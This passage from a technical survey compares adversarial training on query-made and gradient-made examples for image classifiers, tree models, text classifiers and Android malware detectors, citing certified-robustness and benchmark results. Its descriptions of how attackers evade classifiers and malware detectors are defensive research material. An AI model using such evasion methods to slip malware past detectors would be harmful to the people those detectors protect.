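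An attacker now adds a privacy notice to one malicious app and evades the tree. The trainer adds this altered app to the data, labelled as malicious. The group with a notice now contains six harmless apps and one malicious app, so the notice question scores 12/7, or 1.71. The contacts question scores lower, at 10/6, or 1.67, and becomes the tree's first question. A tree with only this question catches all four malicious apps, with or without a notice, but raises one false alarm.

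With slightly different data, the same example might not have changed the first question. If two harmless apps had read the contacts, the question would have changed only after the trainer added a third altered app. A single tree can therefore be very sensitive to the number of adversarial examples in the data. A random forest changes less abruptly because each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data.

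*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) applied adversarial training to boosting by adding new evading inputs to the training data before fitting each tree. On a digit-recognition task, this made the model hard to evade without reducing its accuracy, though the paper does not show whether the method works on every dataset.

A trainer can also account for the attacker when choosing the tree's questions. If any malicious app could add a notice, all ten apps could end up in the same group in the worst case, and the notice question scores 4.8. If the malware can't work without reading contacts, the contacts question still scores 1.6. A lower score is better, so the trainer uses the contacts question from the start, without having to run an attack.

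*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several such methods on six datasets. Groot and Robust RF, two kinds of forest with robust splitting rules, clearly gave the best accuracy for their training time. Gerlach and colleagues consider examples from a directed attack redundant for trees, because robust splitting already accounts for them. A solver can also prove whether any alteration within ε changes a forest's answer, which is rarely possible for large neural networks. Proofs take much longer for deeper trees and larger forests, and the methods that trained well and quickly tended to produce models that were slow to verify.

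Robust splitting works better when the attacker can change each feature separately within a fixed range. Examples made by querying the model are more useful when one edit changes many features together, as the code fragments did in the attacks on Android detectors. A rule that scores one feature at a time can't easily represent such an edit, but an attack can apply it and query the model with the result.

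### A fixed model behind an interface

If the defender can't change the model, the remaining option is to change its input. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a component that cleans each image before the classifier receives it. They call the method ZO-AE-DS, where "ZO" stands for zeroth-order, meaning optimisation that uses a function's values but not its gradients. The training uses random noise instead of adversarial examples, so it isn't strictly adversarial training, but it serves the same purpose.

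The protection comes from randomised smoothing. The defender adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. An attacker who alters the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the most common answer can't change. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common class under noise of standard deviation σ, and p₂ that of the runner-up. No alteration with a Euclidean length below

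R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues used σ = 0.5. If 80% of the noisy copies receive one class and 20% another, R is 0.42. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies and uses cautious bounds, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which keeps p₁ and therefore R small. ZO-AE-DS deals with this in four steps:

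1. **Put a denoiser in front.** This is a neural network that receives the noisy image and tries to restore the original. Its training loss has two parts. One is the squared difference between the restored and original images, which needs no queries. The other is the cross-entropy between the classifier's answers on the two.
2. **Split the gradient.** Ordinary backpropagation shows how the restored image depends on the denoiser's weights. Only the effect of the restored image on the classifier's answer has to come from queries. The estimate therefore has as many dimensions as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, however many weights the denoiser has.
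3. **Shrink the image.** An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image, here to 192 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds it. The defender trains the pair on ordinary images, then freezes the decoder and treats it as part of the classifier. The queries now have to estimate a gradient with only 192 dimensions.
4. **Train the denoiser and encoder together.** For each noisy image, the defender nudges each of the 192 numbers in turn, queries the classifier, and passes the resulting gradient back through the encoder and denoiser.

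The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius above the stated value. The column for radius 0 gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

| How the component in front was trained | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, with gradients | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |
| Denoiser and encoder, with gradients | 76.0 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
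| Denoiser, 192 random directions | 44.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Denoiser and encoder, 192 random directions | 63.1 | 45.7 | 27.8 | 10.9 |
| Denoiser and encoder, 192 single-number nudges | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |

These results fit the earlier formula for the accuracy of gradient estimates. With 192 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.24 with the true gradient. In 192 dimensions the cosine is about 0.71, and changing each of the 192 numbers separately raises it to nearly 1. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises in the same order, from 5.1% to 27.8% to 35.5%. The third method also beats the denoiser trained with gradients but no autoencoder. The fairer comparison is with gradient training of the same two components, which reached 38.5%, so the lack of gradients lowered accuracy by three points.

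With a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the guarantee covers every change to a CIFAR-10 image that alters each colour value by at most 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. This is well below the usual maximum-norm limit of 8/255. The defence also protects only people who reach the model through it, so an attacker who can query the original interface can still attack the unprotected classifier.

The autoencoder works less well on larger images. On ten classes of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compressed each image from 150,528 numbers to 1,152. Even with gradients, adding the autoencoder reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 68.9% to 53.6%, and training with queries instead of gradients reduced it further to 43.1%. *DeepZero* (2023) removed the autoencoder and reached 61.8% with the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate. It nudges coordinates individually, using only a changing subset of them at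 each step.

In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) kept the autoencoder as an option and redesigned the denoiser, with connections that carry fine detail past the layers where the image is most compressed. They also added two loss terms that pull the classifier's outputs on restored images towards those on clean ones. With 192 queries and an autoencoder, they reached 42.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 33.2% when they reran ZO-AE-DS. Their design reached only 36.0% with cross-entropy alone, so the new loss terms account for much of the gain. The older denoiser had failed without an autoencoder, but theirs reached 38.3%.

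At radius 0.75, their full method certified 30.2% of images with 20 queries per gradient estimate but only 23.2% with 192. Better estimates from more queries shouldn't lower that percentage, so differences of a few points between these methods may come from chance or training details.

Copying the model may be a better use of the queries. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, trained a new network to imitate the original model's outputs, then smoothed the copy. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy was 93.0% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the original. After smoothing, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 64.3%, compared with 65.2% for ordinary smoothing of the original. ZO-AE-DS reached only 12.7% with the same number of queries, which cover only about two of its 600 passes over the data. The figures from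 the two papers can't be compared directly, because ordinary smoothing scored 41.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

A defender who has a copy also has its gradients and can train it on PGD examples in the usual way. The copy has to replace the original in use, and making it requires the owner's permission and suitable images. When the team trained copies on a similar but separate dataset, the copies' accuracy fell to between 88% and 89%.

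### Queries in both loops

Sometimes the trainer can set a model's weights and read its loss but can't backpropagate through it. The weight update then has to use estimated gradients, just as the attack does. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, gave a general algorithm for this kind of problem, called ZO-Min-Max. In the notation of the training objective, one round goes like this:

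1. Hold the alteration δ fixed, nudge the weights θ in q random directions, and estimate the gradient of the loss in θ from the changes in loss.
2. Move θ a small step against this estimate and project it back onto the set of allowed weights.
3. Hold the new θ fixed, nudge δ in q random directions, and estimate the gradient in δ.
4. Move δ a small step along this estimate and project it back onto the perturbation set.

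The attacker takes only one step per round and starts the next from the same δ, instead of finishing a search before each weight update. A one-sided version of the algorithm uses exact gradients for the inner step.

Liu, Lu and colleagues proved a bound on how far the algorithm remains from a stationary point, where neither player can improve by a small step. The bound on the average squared distance, measured by the size of these steps, is of the order 1/T + 1/b + d/q, where T is the number of rounds, b the number of data points per estimate, d the number of variables and q the number of directions queried per estimate. More rounds shrink only the first term, so the bound cannot fall below the order of 1/b + d/q without more queries per round. For a network with 270,000 weights, d/q is about 1,400 with 192 directions and falls to 1 only with 270,000 directions.

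The proof assumes that the loss is smooth with bounded gradients and that both players choose from bounded convex sets. It also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, meaning that for fixed weights it curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak. The attacker can then follow that peak in small steps as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks around each image in deep networks, so strong concavity fails there.

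The concavity assumption fails even for the two-feature classifier, because the logistic loss of a linear model is convex in δ. The loss is 0.474 at the original input and 0.744 at the worst corner of the square. Halfway between them it is 0.598, but a concave function would be at least 0.609 there, the average of the two ends. The attacker can still find the worst corner easily, but the convergence proof doesn't apply.

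The experiments tested attacks on models and assigned the roles in the formula differently. In one, ZO-Min-Max looked for a single alteration that would fool two ImageNet networks on two classes of images, while the inner maximisation put more weight on whichever combination of network and class was hardest to fool. In the other, it corrupted 15% of the training data of a logistic regression model, which reduced accuracy from 94% to below 70%. It did almost as well as its gradient-based counterpart in both. Neither experiment trained a deep classifier to resist attacks, so they provide no evidence that ZO-Min-Max can do so.

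Ordinary training without gradients is already difficult. *DeepZero* trained a 270,000-weight network on CIFAR-10 by nudging about 10% of the weights one at a time for each update, and its accuracy was below that of gradient training. In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) say that training from scratch without gradients is still mostly limited to small networks. They attribute this to estimating the full gradient weight by weight, and expect better results from searching a small subspace of the weights.

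Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026), in *From Cursed to Competitive*, questioned the classical result that gradient-free methods may need up to d times as many steps as gradient methods, where d is the dimension. They proved that, for strongly convex losses, the average path converges as quickly as with gradients, and the dimension instead affects how close it gets to the minimum. Their result counts steps, not the queries within each step, and covers ordinary minimisation without an attacker.

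### Which method applies and how many queries it takes

The choice depends first on what the trainer can change. Every row of the table is based on 50,000 training inputs. The first row is based on ten rounds of attack with 150 queries per input, and the last on 50 passes over the data with 1,000 attack queries per input in each pass.

| What the trainer can do | Method | Queries for training |
|---|---|---|
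| Refit the model on new data | Add query-made examples and refit | 75 million |
| Refit trees whose features the attacker changes separately | Robust splitting | None |
| Submit inputs only | Denoiser and encoder in front | 5.8 billion |
| Submit inputs and replace the model with a copy | Imitate it, then harden the copy | 20 million |
| Set the weights and read the loss | Estimated gradients in both loops | 70 billion |

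If a service charged a hundredth of a cent per image, training the denoiser and encoder would cost about $576,000. Smoothing also adds queries when the model is in use, because every answer requires many noisy copies of the image. Li, Wu and colleagues used 4,000 copies per image in their tests. With a local copy of the model, these evaluations don't go through the owner's interface.

In the last row, the attack uses only 2.5 billion of the 70 billion queries. The weight updates use the rest, at about 27,000 model evaluations per image on each pass, so a more efficient attack would hardly reduce the total.

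Before resorting to training without gradients, the trainer should check where the gradients stop. If a file parser feeds a neural network, for example, the parser blocks only the gradient back to the file, so the trainer needs queries for the attack but can still update the network's weights as usual.

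## Query-made and gradient-made examples compared on images

Most image classifiers are neural networks, so their trainers can usually compute gradients. When they make examples from queries instead, it is usually because of gradient masking, where the gradient exists but leads the attack away from inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### How far each search gets for the same work

In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a query attack can approach PGD. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network, on PGD examples from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They then attacked it with up to 100 steps of SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random directions, and repeated the attack with larger samples of directions.

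| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| SPSA, sample of 256 per step | 60.67% |
| SPSA, sample of 512 | 58.10% |
| SPSA, sample of 1,024 | 55.82% |
| SPSA, sample of 2,048 | 54.37% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.03% |

Each doubling of the sample finds fewer additional errors than the one before, and accuracy with the largest sample is still 4.3 points higher than under PGD. That sample takes at least 2,048 model evaluations per step, or about 205,000 for an image that is still classified correctly after all 100 steps. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, 20 PGD steps take the equivalent of 60 forward passes. SPSA was therefore the weaker attack despite using more than 3,000 times as much computation on such an image.

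With even larger samples, SPSA becomes nearly as strong as PGD run for the same number of steps. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with a new loss but without adversarial examples. Ten steps of SPSA reduced its accuracy to 57% with a sample of 128, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192, while ten steps of PGD reduced it to 36%. Fifty steps of PGD reduced it to 24.8%, using less than 1/500 of the largest SPSA attack's maximum compute per image.

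Random search is more efficient than SPSA, but it is also weaker than PGD when queries are limited. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that an undefended WideResNet-28-10 still classified 48.85% of images correctly when Square Attack, a random-search method, had 100 queries per image, and 0.17% when it had 2,500. Dong and colleagues' undefended network of the same design fell to 0.00% under 20 steps of PGD. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large at 60 to 100 forward passes, which is about how many a training loop can use per image when it has to attack every image on every pass.

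### What PGD-trained networks withstand

PGD doesn't always find the worst alteration, so whether PGD training also protects against query attacks partly has to be tested. It did in Dong and colleagues' tests, where the PGD-trained network scored higher under every version of SPSA than under PGD, while the undefended network scored 0% under all of them.

Transfer attacks, which are made using a substitute model, are weaker still. Yang, Lin and colleagues' PGD-trained WideResNet classified 84.66% of unaltered images correctly and 82.69% to 84.11% under four transfer attacks. On MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy was 88.25% under Square Attack and 88.13% under the best white-box attack then known.

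*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes the standard public leaderboard for such results. The leaderboard tests networks with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one is a white-box search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last is Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

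*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of the leaderboard's models in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the leaderboard's tables from about August 2025, lists the same network at 73.10% and ranks another first at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks that other network first. The best robust accuracy is therefore about 73% to 75%, but it is uncertain which network achieves it.

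The averages are much lower. The last column compares each robust model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of a normally trained network of the same or similar design.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
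| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

A snapshot of RobustBench from late 2020 lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 44.04%, so the best result has risen by about 30 points since their 2017 paper. Larger networks and extra training images account for much of the rise, and the leading methods still make their examples with gradients. The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, so it has no results showing how query-made examples would do where gradients fail. Croce and colleagues explain that such models would need query attacks, which in their experience perform less well.

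### How gradient masking works

An example with one feature shows how little it takes to make a gradient misleading. Suppose the attacker can change the feature by any δ between −1 and 1, and the correct class's lead over its closest rival is

lead(δ) = 0.4 − δ + 0.1 sin(20δ)

with the angle in radians. The classifier makes an error when the lead is negative. Without the sine term, the slope is −1 everywhere. FGSM would raise the feature by 1 in its single step and find a lead of −0.6.

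The sine term adds a ripple only 0.1 high, but it changes the slope at the starting point to +1. FGSM now lowers the feature by 1, where the lead is 1.31. PGD with small steps also moves in the wrong direction and stops at a local minimum near δ = −0.05, where the lead is 0.37. The error at δ = 1 remains, with a lead of −0.51.

An attacker who estimates the slope by querying at ±0.01 gets +0.99 and makes the same mistake as FGSM. Querying at ±0.5 gives −1.11, which points towards the error. Random search can try δ = 1 and find the error with one query.

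Agreement between SPSA and PGD is weak evidence against gradient masking, because SPSA with small nudges estimates the same gradient that PGD computes, so a ripple in the loss would mislead both. Pang and colleagues took the agreement in their tests as a sign that the network's robustness was real. In the 2020 RobustBench snapshot, an adversarially trained network from their paper scored 43.48% under AutoAttack. Networks in the paper with similar accuracy on unaltered images scored 54% to 55% under 50 steps of PGD.

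Single-step training can produce a ripple because it reduces the loss only at the point where the step lands. It can lower that loss by removing the error or by reversing the slope at the starting point, which is a much smaller change. Dong and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples aimed at chosen wrong classes. It classified 79.86% of images correctly under FGSM but 0.12% under 20 steps of PGD, much like the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

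PGD exposed the masking in that case, and a trainer can often prevent it without any queries. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single gradient step. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.68% after N-FGSM training and 23.78% after training with ten-step PGD. At 32/255, it was 0.00% after N-FGSM training and 4.13% after PGD training. The obvious remedy when one gradient step fails is therefore to use more of them.

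### Where random search finds more than gradients

PGD also gives misleading results on some networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations limited in the maximum norm, but they limited their own perturbations in the Euclidean norm. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly. Bandits is a query attack that estimates gradients.

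| Euclidean limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 80.1 | 16.7 |
| 2.5 | 69.2 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 57.6 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 0.6 |

At a limit of 2.5, the network appears to resist attack on more than a third of images even after 100 PGD runs per image, but it resists Square Attack on almost none. At 2.0, Bandits did no better than a single PGD run. This fits the one-feature example, in which the advantage comes from a search that doesn't depend on local slopes. The networks' weakness is unsurprising because they had never trained against Euclidean changes of this size. But a trainer who used PGD to extend the training to this new limit would start from examples that miss most of the errors.

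Random search can also need less computation in such cases. Logit squeezing is a defence that penalises large raw scores during training. An MNIST network trained with it had 70.6% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under PGD from one starting point and 5.0% under PGD from 10,000 starting points. One run of Square Attack, with at most 20,000 queries, lowered its accuracy to 2.6%. Even if each PGD run had taken only one step, 10,000 runs would have needed the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes. Square Attack found more errors with less computation, the reverse of the result on networks with reliable gradients.

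Square Attack's advantage is small on networks trained with stronger defenses. One such defense is TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness. The best white-box attack had reduced the accuracy of a TRADES-trained MNIST network to 93.33% at ε = 0.3, and Square Attack reduced it to 92.58%, using up to a million queries per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues also cite a later comparison in which Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST networks tested. These results make Square Attack a valuable test, but a million queries per image on every pass would take too much computation for any training loop.

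Masking also appears among CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. One uses an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which passes on only the largest signals in each layer and makes the output jump as the input changes. After AutoAttack's white-box attacks had finished, Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

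The gradient can also vanish before it reaches the image. Some defences round each brightness value to a few levels, so a tiny change usually has no effect. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier defended this way, trying to make it output a randomly chosen wrong class. Their genetic algorithm, GenAttack, succeeded on 95% of images, compared with 8% for ZOO, which uses finite differences. But a trainer with full access can more simply compute the backward pass as if the rounding weren't there. Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attackers have defeated such defences this way.

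### Examples made on other networks

Ensemble adversarial training is another way to avoid gradient masking. It adds adversarial examples made on other, already trained networks to the training data. Since those networks stay fixed, training can't lower the new network's loss by distorting the gradients that produce the examples. The method became known as a defence against transfer attacks and was the most effective one in a 2017 competition.

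Alzantot and colleagues tested whether the protection extends to an attacker who queries the hardened network directly. They attacked two versions of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 100 images. Each image had a random target class, and the attack could change each colour value by at most 0.05 (about 13/255).

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, ensemble training | Median queries, ordinary | Median queries, ensemble |
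|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 100% | 95% | 11,081 | 21,966 |
| ZOO | 18% | 6% | 2,611,456 | 3,584,623 |
| C&W (white-box) | 100% | 100% | – | – |

The defence roughly doubled the number of queries GenAttack needed and stopped it on only 5% of images. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that ensemble training is much less robust to efficient query attacks than to transfer attacks. The white-box attack in the last row succeeded every time, so the weakness isn't specific to query attacks. The network was still vulnerable to examples made on itself, although it had learned to resist those made on other networks.

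Yang, Lin and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They made 100,000 transfer examples once, before training, and trained a WideResNet on these and the clean images. This took far less work than PGD training, which generated 5 million examples over 100 passes. The WideResNet classified between 87.06% and 90.16% of images correctly under four transfer attacks, more than the PGD-trained network did, but only 1.91% under Square Attack with 2,500 queries.

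The transfer results were suspicious because the network was more accurate on altered images than on unaltered ones, where it reached 83.83%. It had probably learned to recognise traces that the substitute model leaves in its examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues recommend combining their method with a second defence that changes the returned scores to mislead score-based attackers. This raised accuracy under the same Square Attack to 78.56%, but the second defence hides adversarial examples without removing them.

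Both results concern where the examples came from. Copying examples from another network takes little compute, but it is no substitute for attacking the network being trained, whether with gradients or with queries.

### Does hardening help less against label-only attackers?

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that adversarial training is less effective against attackers who see only labels. They compare an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an adversarially trained one, using a measure they call the robustness gain:

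gain = size of the change needed to fool the hardened network ÷ size needed to fool the ordinary one

DeepFool, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, needed a change with a Euclidean length of 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the hardened one, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was lower for three label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump, and it increased with the number of queries.

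Their explanation is that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images and flattens it, and label-only attackers can estimate which way a flat boundary faces more accurately than a curved one. Two observations support this. GeoDA, a label-only attack that assumes a flat boundary, did about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network but needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump on the hardened one. DeepFool, which treats the network as locally linear, took a median of two iterations on the hardened network and four on the ordinary one.

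But a smaller gain doesn't mean weaker protection. The gain is a ratio, and it can be small because an attack with few queries does badly on the ordinary network. Rahmati and colleagues report that, for any given number of queries, all three label-only attacks needed larger changes on the hardened network than on the ordinary one.

A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose a label-only attack runs out of queries while its change is still 4 units longer than DeepFool's on both networks. Its change is then 4.209 on the ordinary network and 7.618 on the hardened one, a gain of only a factor of 1.8. If more queries reduce the excess to 0.4, the changes shrink to 0.609 and 4.018, and the gain rises to 6.6. The gain is below 17 and rises with the number of queries, as Rahmati and colleagues observed, although flatness has no effect in this example. In both cases, the attack needs a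 longer change than DeepFool on the hardened network.

The gain still matters when deciding whether hardening is worth the accuracy it loses on unaltered images. If changes longer than 3 are too visible to use, the attacker with few queries in this example already fails on the ordinary network, so hardening lowers accuracy without adding protection. Under the same limit, the attacker with more queries succeeds against the ordinary network but fails against the hardened one. None of this favours query-made training examples. Rahmati and colleagues didn't train any network on label-only examples, and a network that such training made robust might have an equally flat boundary.

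### Putting the query search inside the training loop

Dong and colleagues' method is similar to using NES during training. They gave each image a distribution of random changes and adjusted its centre and spread to raise the average loss, with a bonus for variety. They wanted varied examples because PGD runs from different starting points tend to end close together. The average Euclidean distance between examples was 1.95 for their method and 1.56 for PGD.

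They adjusted the distributions with exact gradients, however, because they considered the NES estimate far too noisy. Each image took seven steps with five samples per step, which made training about five times slower than seven-step PGD training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 86.89% for the new method and 86.91% for PGD training. The share of images classified correctly under all six white-box attacks in the test was 50.56% for the new method and 48.26% for PGD training.

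The 35 gradient computations per image take about as much compute as 105 forward passes. With the same compute, NES could try only seven directions in each of its seven steps, and its estimate would have a cosine of about 0.05 with the true gradient. Varied examples may well help training, but gradients can supply them with much less compute. It is also unclear how much of the 2.3-point gain comes from variety, since the PGD-trained network didn't receive five times the compute.

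None of these studies trained the same image network on query-made and gradient-made examples with equal compute. A fair experiment could use CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and test two compute budgets per attacked image, equivalent to about 30 and 1,000 forward passes.

| Source of training examples | Budget of 30 | Budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 steps | 33 runs of 10 steps |
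| SPSA | 1 step, 15 directions | 10 steps, 50 directions each |
| Square Attack | 30 queries | 1,000 queries |
| PGD followed by Square Attack | 5 steps, then 15 queries | 16 runs of 10 steps, then 520 queries |

All versions should use the same starting weights, image order, loss for the weight update and number of passes. Each needs several runs with different random seeds, because the differences may be only a point or two. The experimenters should choose the final checkpoint on separate images, then test every network with the same white-box and query attacks, at budgets far above those used in training. They should report accuracy on unaltered images, robust accuracy, total compute and running time.

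Training each network for 100 epochs on the 50,000 images would take the equivalent of about 165 million forward passes at the smaller budget and 5 billion at the larger one. The experiment should cover an ordinary convolutional network and one with masked gradients, such as a k-winners-take-all network.

On the ordinary network, PGD should do clearly better at the smaller budget. Square Attack left almost half the images correctly classified on an undefended WideResNet after 100 queries, so 30 queries would often give the trainer an input that causes no error. The result at the larger budget is harder to predict, especially on the masked network, where repeated PGD runs may keep missing the same errors. For a trainer with gradients, the combined version is the most useful comparison. If it does no better than PGD alone, the queries add nothing beyond what more gradient steps could provide.

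## Query-made and gradient-made examples compared on text, network traffic and malware

On images, every small change to the pixels gives another image, so query-made and gradient-made examples differ mainly in how well the search worked. On text, network traffic and malware, they often differ in realism too. A query-only attacker usually edits a real sentence or program and submits the result. An ordinary gradient attack changes the model's numerical input, and the result may not correspond to any real sentence or program. If training on one kind of example works better, the reason may be the attacker's access, the realism of the examples, or both.

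### Why a gradient step may match no real sentence or program

A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient attack on text changes these numbers. Suppose a film-review classifier uses two numbers per word and adds the first minus the second to the score for a negative review. In "poorly executed comedy", "poorly" has the embedding (1, 0) and adds 1. The near-synonym "faintly", at (0.6, −0.3), would add 0.9, and "superbly", at (−0.6, 1), would add −1.6.

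To lower the score, the attacker takes a signed gradient step, which reduces the first number and raises the second by the same amount. No word lies at the resulting point, so the attacker has to substitute the nearest one. For steps up to about 0.68, the nearest word is still "poorly", so the review stays the same. For larger steps, it is "superbly", which makes the review favourable and so changes its true label. "Faintly" is never the nearest word. An attacker who submits each permitted synonym would need only one query to find that "faintly" lowers the score a little without reversing the meaning.

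With programs, the side effects of an edit cause a similar problem. Suppose the earlier detector, which flags an app if its feature weights add up to more than zero, gives a malicious app a score of 2. The feature that would lower the score most is a call to a calendar function, with a weight of −3. A gradient attack adds only that feature and reaches a score of −1. But real code that reads the calendar also needs a permission worth +2 and a library worth +1.5, so an app with this code scores 2.5 and the detector still catches it. Another piece of code adds two features worth −1 and −1.2, which lowers the score to −0.2. Training on the calendar example teaches the detector about an app that nobody can build, and leaves the weights of the features in the second piece of code unchanged.

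Gradients can still guide realistic edits. An attacker who knows the detector's weights and which features each piece of code adds can sum the weights of those features, get +0.5 and −2.2 for the two pieces, and pick the right one without any queries. For a neural network, the sum is only an estimate because the effect of one feature depends on the others. FENCE, the attack on network traffic described earlier, similarly uses the gradient to choose which field to change.

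Realistic examples usually take longer to make. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds per example for the synonym attack TextFooler, about five times as long as for the character-swapping DeepWordBug. On network traffic, FENCE took 0.95 seconds, about eight times as long as PGD on the same data. For Windows malware, the attack AIMED edits program files and runs them to check that they still work. It took 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002. At those rates, making 1,500 training examples takes 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD, so training on unrealistic examples would save a lot of time if they worked as well.

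### Realism compared at equal access

Dyrmishi and colleagues' text experiment isolates the effect of realism fairly well because DeepWordBug and TextFooler both rely on queries. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for one pass on clean text and four passes on texts altered by one of the two attacks. They tested it with TextFooler and PWWS, another attack that substitutes synonyms. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly.

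| Task | Training examples | Unaltered | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Clean only | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | Clean only | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | Clean only | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
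| | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Against TextFooler, training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave between 12% and 31% of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples gave, and against PWWS it gave between 36% and 56%. PWWS is the fairer test because neither model had trained on its examples, although it resembles TextFooler far more than it does DeepWordBug. The misspellings helped, but clearly less than TextFooler's realistic examples, and training on them for up to 20 passes instead of five didn't close the gap. Even after TextFooler training, the film-review model was wrong on 82% of the texts that TextFooler had altered.

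Berger and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic attacks on Android malware detectors. None of the attacks used gradients. Two of their training attacks changed only the feature list, without checking whether a working app could have the resulting features. Coordinate Greedy changes features one by one to lower the detector's score, with a penalty for large changes. Salt and Pepper flips random features until the detector makes an error. The realistic attacks edited the apps themselves in fixed or random ways, without consulting the detector. The table shows how many of 100 altered apps each of two detectors caught. Both detectors use the same features.

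| Detector and realistic test attack | No hardening | Coordinate Greedy | Salt and Pepper | Trained on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: disguise all permissions | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Linear: disguise some permissions | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| Linear: hide suspicious calls and addresses | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Linear: encrypt text | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Neural: disguise all permissions | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
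| Neural: disguise some permissions | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |
| Neural: hide suspicious calls and addresses | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Neural: encrypt text | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |

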